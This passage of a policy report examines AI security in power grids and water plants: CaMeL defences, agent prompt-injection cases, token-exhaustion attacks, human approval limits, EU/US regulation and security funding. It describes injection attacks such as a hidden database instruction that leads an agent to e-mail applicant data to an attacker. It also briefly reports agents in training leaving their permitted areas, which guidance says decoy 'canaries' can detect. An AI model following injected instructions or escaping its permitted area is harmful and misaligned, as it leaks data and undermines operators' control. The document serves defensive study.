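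The contractor could still trick the quarantined model into returning P9 when the report is about P7. Willison's original proposal had a similar gap, and the rules in step 3 are meant to close it. The company could allow automatic work orders only for pumps on the contractor's schedule and send orders for other pumps to a supervisor. But if P9 is also on the schedule, the false order will go through. Someone also has to write these rules and keep them up to date, which makes Willison nervous even though he has worked on application security for two decades.

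CaMeL stops most attacks in tests, but researchers disagree about how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it defeats nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a common test for agents, while completing a comparable number of tasks. In a later test for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw, a rival design. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the test and had a reason to favor their own system, so the actual loss of usefulness may be smaller.

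The figures most relevant to a plant come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which tested teams of agents with five different language models. When each agent used CaMeL, the average success rate of attacks fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, the share of tasks that the agents completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

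Much of the difficulty arises because the privileged model has to write its program before the data's format is known. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output to get reasonable results.

The average also combines very different results across models. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%, but GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without it. A company with a strong model may still have reason to accept the loss of usefulness. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model in a large test, and CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

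CaMeL can also fail when protected agents work together. In one experiment, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The database held a hidden instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their plans, but the coordinator included the summary in its message to the third agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request and e-mailed the data to the attacker.

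The researchers then made the agents send instructions and data separately, which stopped every attack in their tests but lowered task success by another 3.2 points. A utility that connects two agents should therefore test them together, even if each has passed its own tests.

### From a corrupted document to an unsafe recommendation

CaMeL limits an agent's actions, but it can't verify that a document is true. *SoK*, a CSIRO review (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case where this matters. An electricity grid operator uses a vendor's assistant to assess incidents, plan maintenance and advise staff. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes about the grid's layout and vendor notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks like normal procedure.

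An operator with too many alerts and too little time accepts the advice. Acting on it strains neighbouring parts of the grid, and other tools that reuse the false information slow the recovery.

Suppose the attacker has altered a vendor's notice so that it tells staff to switch off a power line's protection before they look for a fault. (The protection is equipment that disconnects the line when something goes wrong.) The company could stop the attack at several points:

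| Stage | Barrier | How the attack could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The notice enters the document library | Staff check the vendor's digital signature, and an engineer approves any change to a procedure | The attacker controls the vendor's signing system, and the engineer trusts the notice |
| The assistant reads the notice | CaMeL keeps hidden instructions from adding actions | The false advice still appears in the assistant's answer |
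| The assistant recommends switching off the protection | An ordinary program compares the advice with a list of approved steps | Someone has already updated the list from the same notice |
| The operator considers the advice | A colleague checks it against the original procedure and live readings | Both are in a hurry or have only the assistant's summary |
| Someone sends the command | The assistant has no access to the controls, and a conventional interlock refuses to switch off protection on a live line | The operator overrides the interlock |
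| Other tools reuse the advice | Staff use the logs to find and withdraw every answer based on the notice | Staff discover the problem too late |

Thapa and colleagues call this general approach "bounded deployment", in which the company limits what the AI may do, what it connects to and how far a mistake's effects can spread. They argue that changes to the model alone are rarely the most effective defence.

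Several barriers protect the company much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the signature check, the approved list, the colleague and the interlock each let through one attack in ten. If they failed independently, one attack in 10,000 would get past all four. But if the vendor also supplies the approved list, an attacker who controls the vendor can defeat both the signature check and the list. The two would then count as a single barrier, and one attack in 1,000 would succeed. The interlock is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on any document.

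### When AI capacity runs out

The grid company could also lose its assistant by running out of tokens, even if no one corrupts it. Language model providers often charge by the token and limit how many a customer may use. ExecutiveGov reported that the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on this problem in October 2026. Agents make token use hard to forecast because they reprocess earlier material at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads everything so far, a ten-step task uses 55,000 tokens and a 100-step task uses about 5 million.

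An attacker can exploit these limits. In a "denial-of-tokens" attack, automated requests use up a company's allowance and lock its staff out. A "denial-of-wallet" attack runs up the bill, for example by making a model process its own output repeatedly. The agencies advise companies to watch for sudden jumps in token use, which can also mean someone is stealing data.

They suggest reserving capacity first for cyber defence and incident response, then for core business such as compliance, and slowing routine tasks such as drafting e-mails when demand is high. This costs more, but it could matter a great deal to the grid company, whose staff would probably use the assistant most during a storm or an attack.

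The agencies also recommend spreading work across several providers and, for infrastructure operators, having a manual fallback. The company would have to test the second provider's model before an emergency, because its answers may differ from the first's. The generator model is less exposed because it can run on the company's own server, where no provider limits its use.

### The limits of human approval

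Nearly all this advice relies at some point on a person to approve or reject what the AI proposes. In August, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that people review and approve agents' actions. But approval takes time, and agents can easily produce more requests than a person can check.

Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions in an eight-hour shift, and a proper check of each takes five minutes. A supervisor who never takes a break can check only 96 of them, and must delay the rest or approve them without a proper check. If the company asks her to approve only the 20 actions that would be hard to undo, the checks take an hour and 40 minutes. The May guidance supports this approach, since it tells organisations to sort actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility.

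Even a supervisor with enough time may stop paying attention. Willison warns that people who constantly have to approve actions may start saying yes to everything, and he mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent e-mail while jetlagged. An operator whose assistant has been right for months may also accept its one corrupted answer. The generator model poses the opposite danger, because technicians who find five or six false alarms for every real one may start ignoring every alarm.

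Approval is also worth little if the supervisor knows only what the AI has told her. She needs to see the original document or a reading from a separate sensor, and to be able to refuse without getting into trouble for the delay.

Some decisions leave too little time for human review. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, a problem can grow before operators notice it. If equipment has to respond within a second, nobody has time to approve the action, so conventional protection should act without waiting for a person or a model. In the generator case, a maintenance planner has up to 30 days to send a technician and look at the results before approving a repair. But a control-room operator with a fault spreading across the grid may have only a minute, so the company should agree on the response and practise it beforehand.

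## What do laws and standards require?

The EU requires makers to build security into most connected products and some AI systems, but most of these duties begin only in December 2027. In the United Kingdom and the United States, the binding rules for infrastructure apply mainly to operators, while AI makers mostly receive advice. None of the main rules deals specifically with AI in operational technology (OT). A company that sells AI to a power grid operator must therefore work out its duties from separate rules for AI, software and utilities.

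These are the main binding rules:

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Start | Proof of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk AI | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 for AI in infrastructure | The maker's own assessment and declaration |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Makers of connected hardware and software | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 | Reports through an EU platform |
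| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | The same makers | Secure design, safe default settings and repair of flaws | 11 December 2027 | The maker's declaration, plus an outside assessment for some products |
| EU NIS2 directive | Operators in sectors such as energy, water and transport | Risk management and incident reports | National laws, due by 17 October 2024 | Inspections and audits by national authorities |
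| UK NIS Regulations | Operators of essential services | Risk management and incident reports | May 2018 | Inspections by sector regulators |
| US grid standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Access control, patching, supplier checks and incident reports | Already in force | Audits, backed by fines |

### The AI Act's high-risk category

Article 15 applies only to systems the AI Act classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires makers to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. The system must resist outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change its outputs. Where appropriate, the maker must also take measures against data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidential data. Article 15 goes further than CISA's definition of secure by design because it also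 covers someone who causes a model to make errors by tampering with a sensor.

The article's phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" probably covers prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it. It also lists backups and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, so a simple safety controller that can overrule the model would help a maker comply.

The word "appropriate" weakens Article 15, which sets no test and no maximum failure rate, so a maker whose model resists 98% of attacks can't tell from the text whether that is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. European standards are meant to supply the detail, but they are late. A maker that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply.

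According to Statewatch's *Annex I*, the high-risk category for infrastructure covers AI used as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

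The generator model would probably fall outside the category. Draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page exclude a tool that predicts when gas pipelines need maintenance, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The generator's ordinary overheating protection also works independently of the model. The exclusion is a reasonable way to reward careful design, since a plant that stays safe without its model needs the law's protection less. But an attacker could still use the model to hide a fault until an expensive generator broke.

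The draft guidelines also leave some doubt about what counts as a safety component. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says they include AI that detects maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if not addressed. AI that detects when a generator is close to failure might well qualify.

Under the draft, the operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same model can therefore be high-risk at one utility and not at another. McCann FitzGerald notes that a utility need not tell the maker whether it has this status. It can instead write the high-risk requirements into its purchasing documents. A cautious maker would probably build for the stricter case, but its costs would then be higher than those of a competitor that didn't. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance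 software, says the final guidelines should appear by the end of 2026.

Responsibility can also move between companies. If a contractor turns a general-purpose AI system into a safety component, the contractor takes on the maker's duties. The original maker must then supply documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. But the maker doesn't have to do this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale could therefore leave the contractor responsible for a system it can't properly examine.

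### Why older AI may stay outside the Act

The duties for high-risk infrastructure AI were originally due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them because neither the standards nor many of the national authorities were ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July, six days before the deadline. AI that forms part of products under certain EU safety laws has until 2 August 2028. AI in machinery will get its own requirements under the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by the same date.

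Systems on the market before the deadline stay exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so it also covers units that the maker sells later. If a maker sells the first copy of a safety system in November 2027 and an identical copy in 2032, the second copy could run in a plant for 15 years, until 2047, without ever having to meet Article 15. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

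A significant redesign brings in all the duties at once, which gives makers a reason to release products early and then avoid large improvements. The law also leaves open how much retraining counts as a change of design. Retraining a model to remove poisoned data is a repair, and it would be a pity if the law made that more expensive than leaving the model alone.

Even after 2027, most infrastructure operators won't see an independent certificate. Among the stand-alone uses on the high-risk list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. Makers of infrastructure AI will assess their own systems, sign a declaration and keep technical documents for the authorities. They risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. Outside assessment wouldn't guarantee good security, since auditors passed many of the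 weak controllers in OT:ICEFALL.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to ordinary software and hardware as well as AI. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, it covers products that connect directly or indirectly to a device or network, so both a pump controller and the software around a model are likely to qualify. Of these laws, it comes closest to making secure by design compulsory. From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, so a controller that lets anyone on the internet log in with "1111" would be very hard to sell legally. Makers must also provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years and should be longer for products with longer lives.

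The reporting duties have already begun. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and the final report on an incident is due within a month of the fuller notice.

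Makers must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. If a maker is too slow, the national response team that received the report can inform users, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex. That would have helped the operators who couldn't tell that notices about ProConOS applied to their controllers.

The Act gives old products much less protection. Apart from the reporting duty, its requirements generally apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duty applies even without such changes, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says it continues after the maker stops supporting the product. A maker that learns of attacks on a 20-year-old controller must report them, but may have no duty under the Act to repair the controller. It also doesn't have to search its old products for flaws.

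The two EU acts overlap on cybersecurity. Under the wording that Better Regulation reproduces, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it passes three tests:

- The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
- The maker handles vulnerabilities as that act requires.
- The maker's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 demands.

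The third test matters most for AI. Without it, a maker could secure the server and its passwords, ignore data poisoning, and still claim to comply. Accuracy and robustness remain duties separate from security under the AI Act, but it may be hard to tell whether a model that fails on slightly altered readings has a robustness problem or a security problem.

### Rules for operators

NIS2 makes operators responsible for the security of their own networks and systems, and requires them to manage risks from suppliers. Senior managers must approve the security measures and can be liable for failures. After a serious incident, operators must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. The directive sets no technical requirements for AI, but the electricity company must account for its suppliers' weaknesses, which gives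 it a reason to ask the generator model's vendor about security.

Britain's NIS Regulations of 2018 work in a similar way. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend them to large data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that a regulator designates as critical. As introduced, it also covers companies that control large amounts of electrical load through smart appliances such as car chargers. An AI firm that balances load this way could become a regulated operator as well as a supplier. The bill leaves much of the detail to later regulations, so not every duty would start as soon as it passes.

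The US has no general law like NIS2, and its rules vary greatly by sector. Some of the strictest are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards for the high-voltage grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes them, and a federal regulator makes them binding. Operators must check for new security patches at least every 35 days, then install them or make a plan to reduce the risk. They also need a plan for security risks in what they buy, including how vendors will tell them about incidents and flaws. The standards mostly don't cover the local lines that deliver power to homes.

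Water companies face weaker rules. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction in October. Attackers compromised the controller in Aliquippa the following month. An inspection might not have reached that plant in time, but inspectors could easily find a fault like a default password.

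### Advice for makers of AI

The broadest advice is still the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* from November 2023. CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led the work, and 23 organisations endorsed it. The guidelines cover every kind of AI and are mainly for companies that provide it. They divide the work into four stages, which would apply to the generator model like this:

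1. **Secure design.** The vendor considers how someone might attack the model and what harm could follow. It then weighs security against performance when it chooses the type of model, and might prefer a simpler one that engineers can check.
2. **Secure development.** The vendor checks its suppliers, protects and documents the training data, and records shortcuts that it will have to repair later.
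3. **Secure deployment.** The vendor protects the model and the computers it runs on, prepares for incidents, tests the system before release and makes the safest settings the default.
4. **Secure operation and maintenance.** The vendor and the electricity company watch for strange inputs and outputs, test updates as carefully as new versions, and share what they learn.

Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, builds on these stages. It has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the end of a system's life, when the owner must dispose of the data and model safely. This is sensible for plants because a discarded generator model could still reveal how the plant runs.

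The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. No law requires vendors to follow the standard, but a buyer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. Following it doesn't give a vendor a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

In the US, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. According to Mondaq, it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft goes through NIST's general security framework and gives each item a priority from one to three for each of these areas. Where AI needs nothing special, the draft says that "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which fits Lai and Spring's view that AI is software. It also advises companies to check the origin of data as rigorously as that of software and hardware.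 A separate NIST project is adapting the institute's catalogue of security controls to AI and should give more detailed instructions.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published in November 2024, gives separate tasks to cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. This could help a utility settle who does what, but the framework was always voluntary and has lost much of its political support. It came from a board set up under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

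The newest US advice is a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents in "super intelligence training and evaluation", which NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published on 16 October 2026. Federal agencies have had instructions since September to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so the term doesn't necessarily mean a system smarter than people. As National Law Review explains, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that use agents can apply them too.

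The agencies advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings. They recommend allowing connections only to approved addresses, keeping agents away from the logs, and planting "canaries", which are decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. After an incident, they advise developers to rebuild the system from verified copies and check that the improved controls would have caught the same behaviour. This advice closely matches the failures in OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests over the summer.

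The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits, such as moving physical equipment without authorisation. But if an agent follows an instruction that an attacker hid in a contractor's report, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker, so the incident belongs with ordinary cyber attacks. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but a plant operator who sees a valve open unexpectedly won't know at first which kind of incident it is.

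### A load-balancing model in the EU and the US

Suppose an American company sells a model that helps grid companies share electrical load among their lines. One customer is in the EU and has critical-entity status, and the other runs part of the high-voltage grid in the US. The rules that apply depend heavily on what the model does:

| What the model does | EU AI Act, under the draft examples | US grid standards |
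|---|---|---|
| Forecasts tomorrow's demand | Probably not high-risk | Probably outside |
| Spots anomalies so that staff can redistribute load | Probably high-risk | Covered if a failure could harm the grid within 15 minutes |
| Redistributes load by itself every five minutes | Probably high-risk if a failure could endanger people or property | Probably covered |

The US column reflects a test in the grid standards, which cover a computer if its loss or misuse would harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes, whether or not its software uses AI. Judging a computer by the harm it could cause seems more practical than judging it by its maker's stated purpose, although the test could miss a poisoned forecast that leads to bad decisions the next day.

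The EU examples are harder to reconcile. The European Commission treats a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution as high-risk. Yet it excludes one that warns the control centre of a coming outage, partly because staff decide what to do. It also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link to harm. However, the July definition includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which a large blackout can do. Addleshaw Goddard adds that, under the draft's general principles, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. The load-balancing company would be wise to get legal advice before relying on any of these examples.

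Suppose the company first sold the forecasting version in 2026 and adds automatic control in 2028. The addition would probably count as a significant change of design, so the company would have to meet Article 15 before selling the new version in the EU. The Cyber Resilience Act would also apply in full if the customer installs the software. A version that runs only as a cloud service might fall outside that act, because the act covers remote processing mainly when a product needs it to work. In the US, the company could sell the same version without meeting any comparable federal requirement for the model's security, but it would have to satisfy its customer, which must meet the grid standards.

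If an attacker exploits a flaw in the new version and the company finds out at noon on a Monday, it must send the EU an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller notice by noon on Thursday. Because the company has no main office in the EU, EU law sets an order for deciding which country receives the report, starting with the country of its authorised representative and then that of its importer. The European grid company reports separately under NIS2. In the US, the grid company must report a successful attack on a covered system within one hour of confirming it. A 2022 law also directs CISA to require reports from infrastructure companies within 72 hours, and CISA's proposal included makers of OT products. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule.

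These deadlines help only if someone notices the attack. If the grid company mistakes the effects of tampering for ordinary forecasting errors and retrains the model without telling anyone, neither the maker nor the authorities will learn that other customers are at risk.

### The missing standard for AI in plants

The load-balancing company could follow every standard in this field and find little in them about its actual product. IEC 62443, the main international series on the security of industrial control systems, sets out how makers should develop secure components and how operators should divide a plant's network into zones. It has no specific test for data poisoning or adversarial inputs. ETSI's standard covers those threats but not controllers that can't restart or equipment that lasts for 20 years. A 2024 technical report from the standards bodies ISO and IEC discusses AI in functional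 safety, but safety is only part of the problem, and such reports set no requirements.

Combining these documents would probably be adequate for a model that only gives advice. For a model that controls equipment, the two kinds of standard can conflict. Security advice for AI favours updating a model promptly and isolating it quickly if it behaves strangely, but a plant has to test updates first and needs a simpler controller ready to take over before it disconnects the model.

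A standard for AI in OT would need to set a time limit for that handover, require tests with false sensor readings, and specify which model changes require the operator to revalidate the plant. CISA's December 2025 principles address some of these points, but they are advice to operators, and no maker has to follow them.

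## Who should pay for security?

Makers should probably pay for most of the security in new products, because they can usually prevent a flaw for less than it costs their customers to live with it. People disagree mainly about how to get them to pay. Some trust makers' own promises, while others want buyers, courts or governments to pressure them. Small operators will need public money in any case, since pressuring makers does little to secure the equipment already in their plants.

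Makers tend to pass the cost of security on to buyers, so the choice of who pays matters mostly because it determines who has a reason to act. Suppose secure remote access would cost a controller maker $400,000 to develop, and 200 utilities buy the controller. The maker could recover the money by adding $2,000 to the price. If it skips the work, each utility might spend $10,000 on its own protection, for a total of $2 million. The utilities would be $1.6 million better off if the maker did the work, even though they would pay for all of it.

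### CISA's pledge

The case for voluntary commitments is that makers know their products best and can start without waiting for a law. They may also talk more openly to an agency that can't punish them. CISA announced its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software makers. Jack Cable, who helped run it, said in The Record's *CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* that about 150 people usually came to monthly meetings where signers compared their work in confidence. He thought the pledge was helping companies improve faster than before.

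Under CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, a company promises to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals within a year:

- Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication.
- Reduce default passwords.
- Reduce one or more vulnerability classes.
- Get more customers to install patches.
- Publish a policy that lets outsiders test products and report flaws without fear of a lawsuit.
- Publish timely CVE records that give the cause of each flaw.
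- Give customers the logs they need to detect an intrusion.

CISA neither enforces its Secure by Design pledge nor checks whether companies keep it. The pledge covers business software but not physical products, although companies may include them. Its goal on default passwords would have addressed the weakness in the Unitronics controllers, which attackers accessed with the password "1111", but a controller maker could sign the pledge without changing its controllers. None of the goals deals specifically with AI.

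An earlier version of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) reports that the list had grown to 367 by June 2026. The earlier version included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the water technology company Xylem. It didn't include Anthropic, OpenAI or the controller makers Siemens, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, though any of them could have joined since.

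Far fewer companies have reported results than have signed the pledge. Six months after the launch, Cable counted about 15 reports with concrete progress. In mid-2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from only ten companies. The page omitted Okta and Sophos, which had also described their progress, but even if it had missed a few dozen reports, most signers would still have none.

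The reports mostly measure what companies offer and what customers switch on. A company might publish the share of its users with multi-factor authentication, or the share that receives automatic updates. These figures are useful, but they don't show how many attacks the measures stopped. Counts of published flaws are even harder to interpret, because a rise may only mean that the company is searching more thoroughly.

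### Why nobody knows whether the pledge worked

The pledge has no control group. Companies chose whether to sign, and many signers may already have planned the improvements they later reported.

Suppose the share of signers' customers using multi-factor authentication rose from 50% before the pledge to 70% a year later, while the share among customers of similar companies that never signed rose from 40% to 57%. Then 17 percentage points of the signers' 20-point gain would probably have come without the pledge. The pledge may have caused the other three, but signers may also have gained them because they already cared more about security.

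A better test would compare the first 68 signers with later ones during the months before the later ones joined. This would require the same measurements from every company, but signers may choose which products to report on and how. Cable said that CISA was collecting its own data on CVE records and disclosure policies. It had to rely on what companies published about default passwords and vulnerability classes.

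CISA's review of vulnerabilities in its 2024 and 2025 fiscal years is discouraging, though it doesn't test the pledge directly. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to "stubborn" types, which have appeared almost every year since 2019 on a standard list of the 25 worst software weaknesses. Some of the flaws must be in code older than the pledge, so signers could have kept every promise and still appeared in the catalogue. CISA blamed software makers' culture for the flaws that persist, but according to Help Net Security it didn't examine why voluntary pledges had achieved so little.

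### A smaller CISA

Cable said in an interview that CISA wanted a civil-society organisation to judge signers' progress, and that CISA would also publish its own reports. Within about six months of the interview, he and the programme's other two senior advisers had left. Cable left at the end of the Biden administration, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led the programme, announced their resignations in April 2025.

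By then software companies had softened the pledge. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA's original plan contained firmer commitments, which executives resisted because they saw them as regulation in disguise. In March 2025 the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", but did not name the pledge. After the resignations, CISA's acting director said the agency remained committed to the principles, though its approach would "evolve".

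CISA also lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its staff, in the first months of President Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Supporters of the cuts described them as part of a wider effort to remove inefficiency, Bhakta (2026) reports in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025), a review for the project that continues Congress's Cyberspace Solarium Commission, argued that the cuts had weakened CISA's ability to support operators on the ground.

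The administration is hiring again. In June, Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) described a plan to recruit 329 people for critical roles, while the homeland security secretary thought CISA needed about 600. The White House has since said that CISA has added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more. If it succeeds, rebuilding the agency's experience will still take much longer than restoring its headcount.

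Software security has a smaller place in CISA's plans than it used to. The agency's strategic plan for 2024 to 2026 looked forward to technology products being "secure by design and default". Its new strategy, published on 26 October 2026, promises guidance and best practices on software security as one part of its work on national cyber defence, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA will concentrate its resources on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage. This is a reasonable use of a reduced staff, but a town's water company may be a low priority.

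Secure by design has survived inside CISA. *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an official linked new guidance on reporting flaws to the initiative. Lord and Zabierek, who ran the pledge, have launched a nonprofit outside the agency to measure software security and change the incentives behind it. *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026) argues that operators who install updates faster are absorbing the cost of defects they didn't create, and that this can't keep pace with AI that finds flaws. It also asks for donations, but the shift from collecting promises to changing incentives is notable given their role in the pledge.

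### What buyers can demand

Others would rely on customers to demand security. If buyers refuse insecure products, makers have a commercial reason to improve them, and no regulator has to decide which technique is best. CISA's *Secure by Demand* guidance, published in August 2024, gives buyers questions to ask before they sign, such as which vulnerability classes the maker has eliminated, whether strong authentication is on by default and whether the basic price includes security logs. In January 2025 CISA and its partners published a version for buyers of operational technology (OT).

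For AI in a plant, an operator could turn CISA's advice into contract terms such as these:

- **A list of components.** The vendor lists the software libraries in the product, the AI model and its version, and updates the list with each release. Such a list could have told operators whether their controllers contained ProConOS.
- **The right to switch the AI off.** The rest of the product must keep working, and the warranty and support must continue. Without those conditions, an operator might have the right to turn off the generator model but lose its vibration display as well.
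- **No constant internet link.** The product must run on the operator's premises and accept updates that staff have checked first. The operator may then lose some features, such as comparisons with other customers' generators.
- **Notice of problems.** The vendor reports security flaws and any signs that its AI gives unsafe advice, within a fixed number of days.

A large electricity company might get all of this, but a small water utility probably won't. Suppose the utility wants one AI-assisted pump controller for $15,000. Negotiating the contract could easily cost the vendor more in legal fees than its profit on the sale, so the vendor will offer its standard terms or walk away. The utility can choose a product without AI, which may be its best option, but only if somebody sells one that meets its needs.

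Small utilities have more influence when they buy together. If 100 of them bought through a state association, the vendor would be bidding for $1.5 million and could negotiate one contract for everyone. Large buyers can also help small ones without meaning to. When the US Air Force got Honeywell to strengthen Multics, every customer received the improvements in the standard product. If a maker charges extra for its secure version, only the customers who pay for it get the improvements.

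Buyers also can't tell from contract terms whether a product is secure. A vendor can answer every question in the guidance confidently and still sell an insecure product, perhaps without knowing it. Bright Defense, which sells reviews of suppliers, points out that even the pledge's signers have no common audit format, so buyers can't easily compare them. A contract is stronger if it makes the vendor liable when its answers prove false.

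### The EU makes software makers liable

Supporters of liability argue that a maker will take more care when it pays for the harm its product causes. In the two-firm race, taking care became the better choice only when a maker bore more than 30 of the 40 units of harm. A court can also judge a case after the facts are known, so lawmakers don't have to predict which protections will work.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies this idea to software, including AI, whether the software is inside a device or runs in the cloud. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern those sold earlier. Member states must write the new rules into their own laws by that date. If a country is late, an injured person there generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, so the starting date may vary in practice.

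Suppose an attacker exploits a flaw in a water plant's controller, adds too much of a treatment chemical and makes residents ill. A resident could claim compensation from the controller's maker without proving that it was careless, but she would have to show that the controller was defective and that the defect harmed her. A court may presume that the controller was defective if it didn't meet mandatory safety requirements or if the maker withholds evidence the court ordered it to produce. The maker can't reduce its liability to her by blaming the attacker, or exclude it by contract. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a security update needed to keep the product safe.

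The directive would help the water company much less. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used exclusively for work. The company would have to try to recover the cost of its ruined pumps under its contract, which may limit the maker's liability. An attack that breaks equipment but injures nobody could therefore cost the maker very little under the directive.

The time limit for claims is also short compared with how long plant equipment stays in use. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product goes on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A controller that a utility installs in 2027 and keeps until 2042 would be outside the normal limit for its last five years, when it is probably easiest to attack. A substantial modification to the product starts a new period.

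AI makes it harder to decide what counts as a defect. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. An unchecked buffer is fairly easy to call defective because makers know how to avoid it. No maker can yet promise that a language model will never follow a hidden instruction, so a court might instead ask whether the maker should have connected such a model to a pump.

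President Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. The law would have set a higher standard of care for some high-risk uses and given a "safe harbour" from liability to makers that followed recognised secure-development practices. Congress had passed no such law when Biden left office in January 2025, and CISA's new strategy relies on guidance for software security. American utilities still depend largely on their contracts and on ordinary state law.

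### Would liability do more harm than good?

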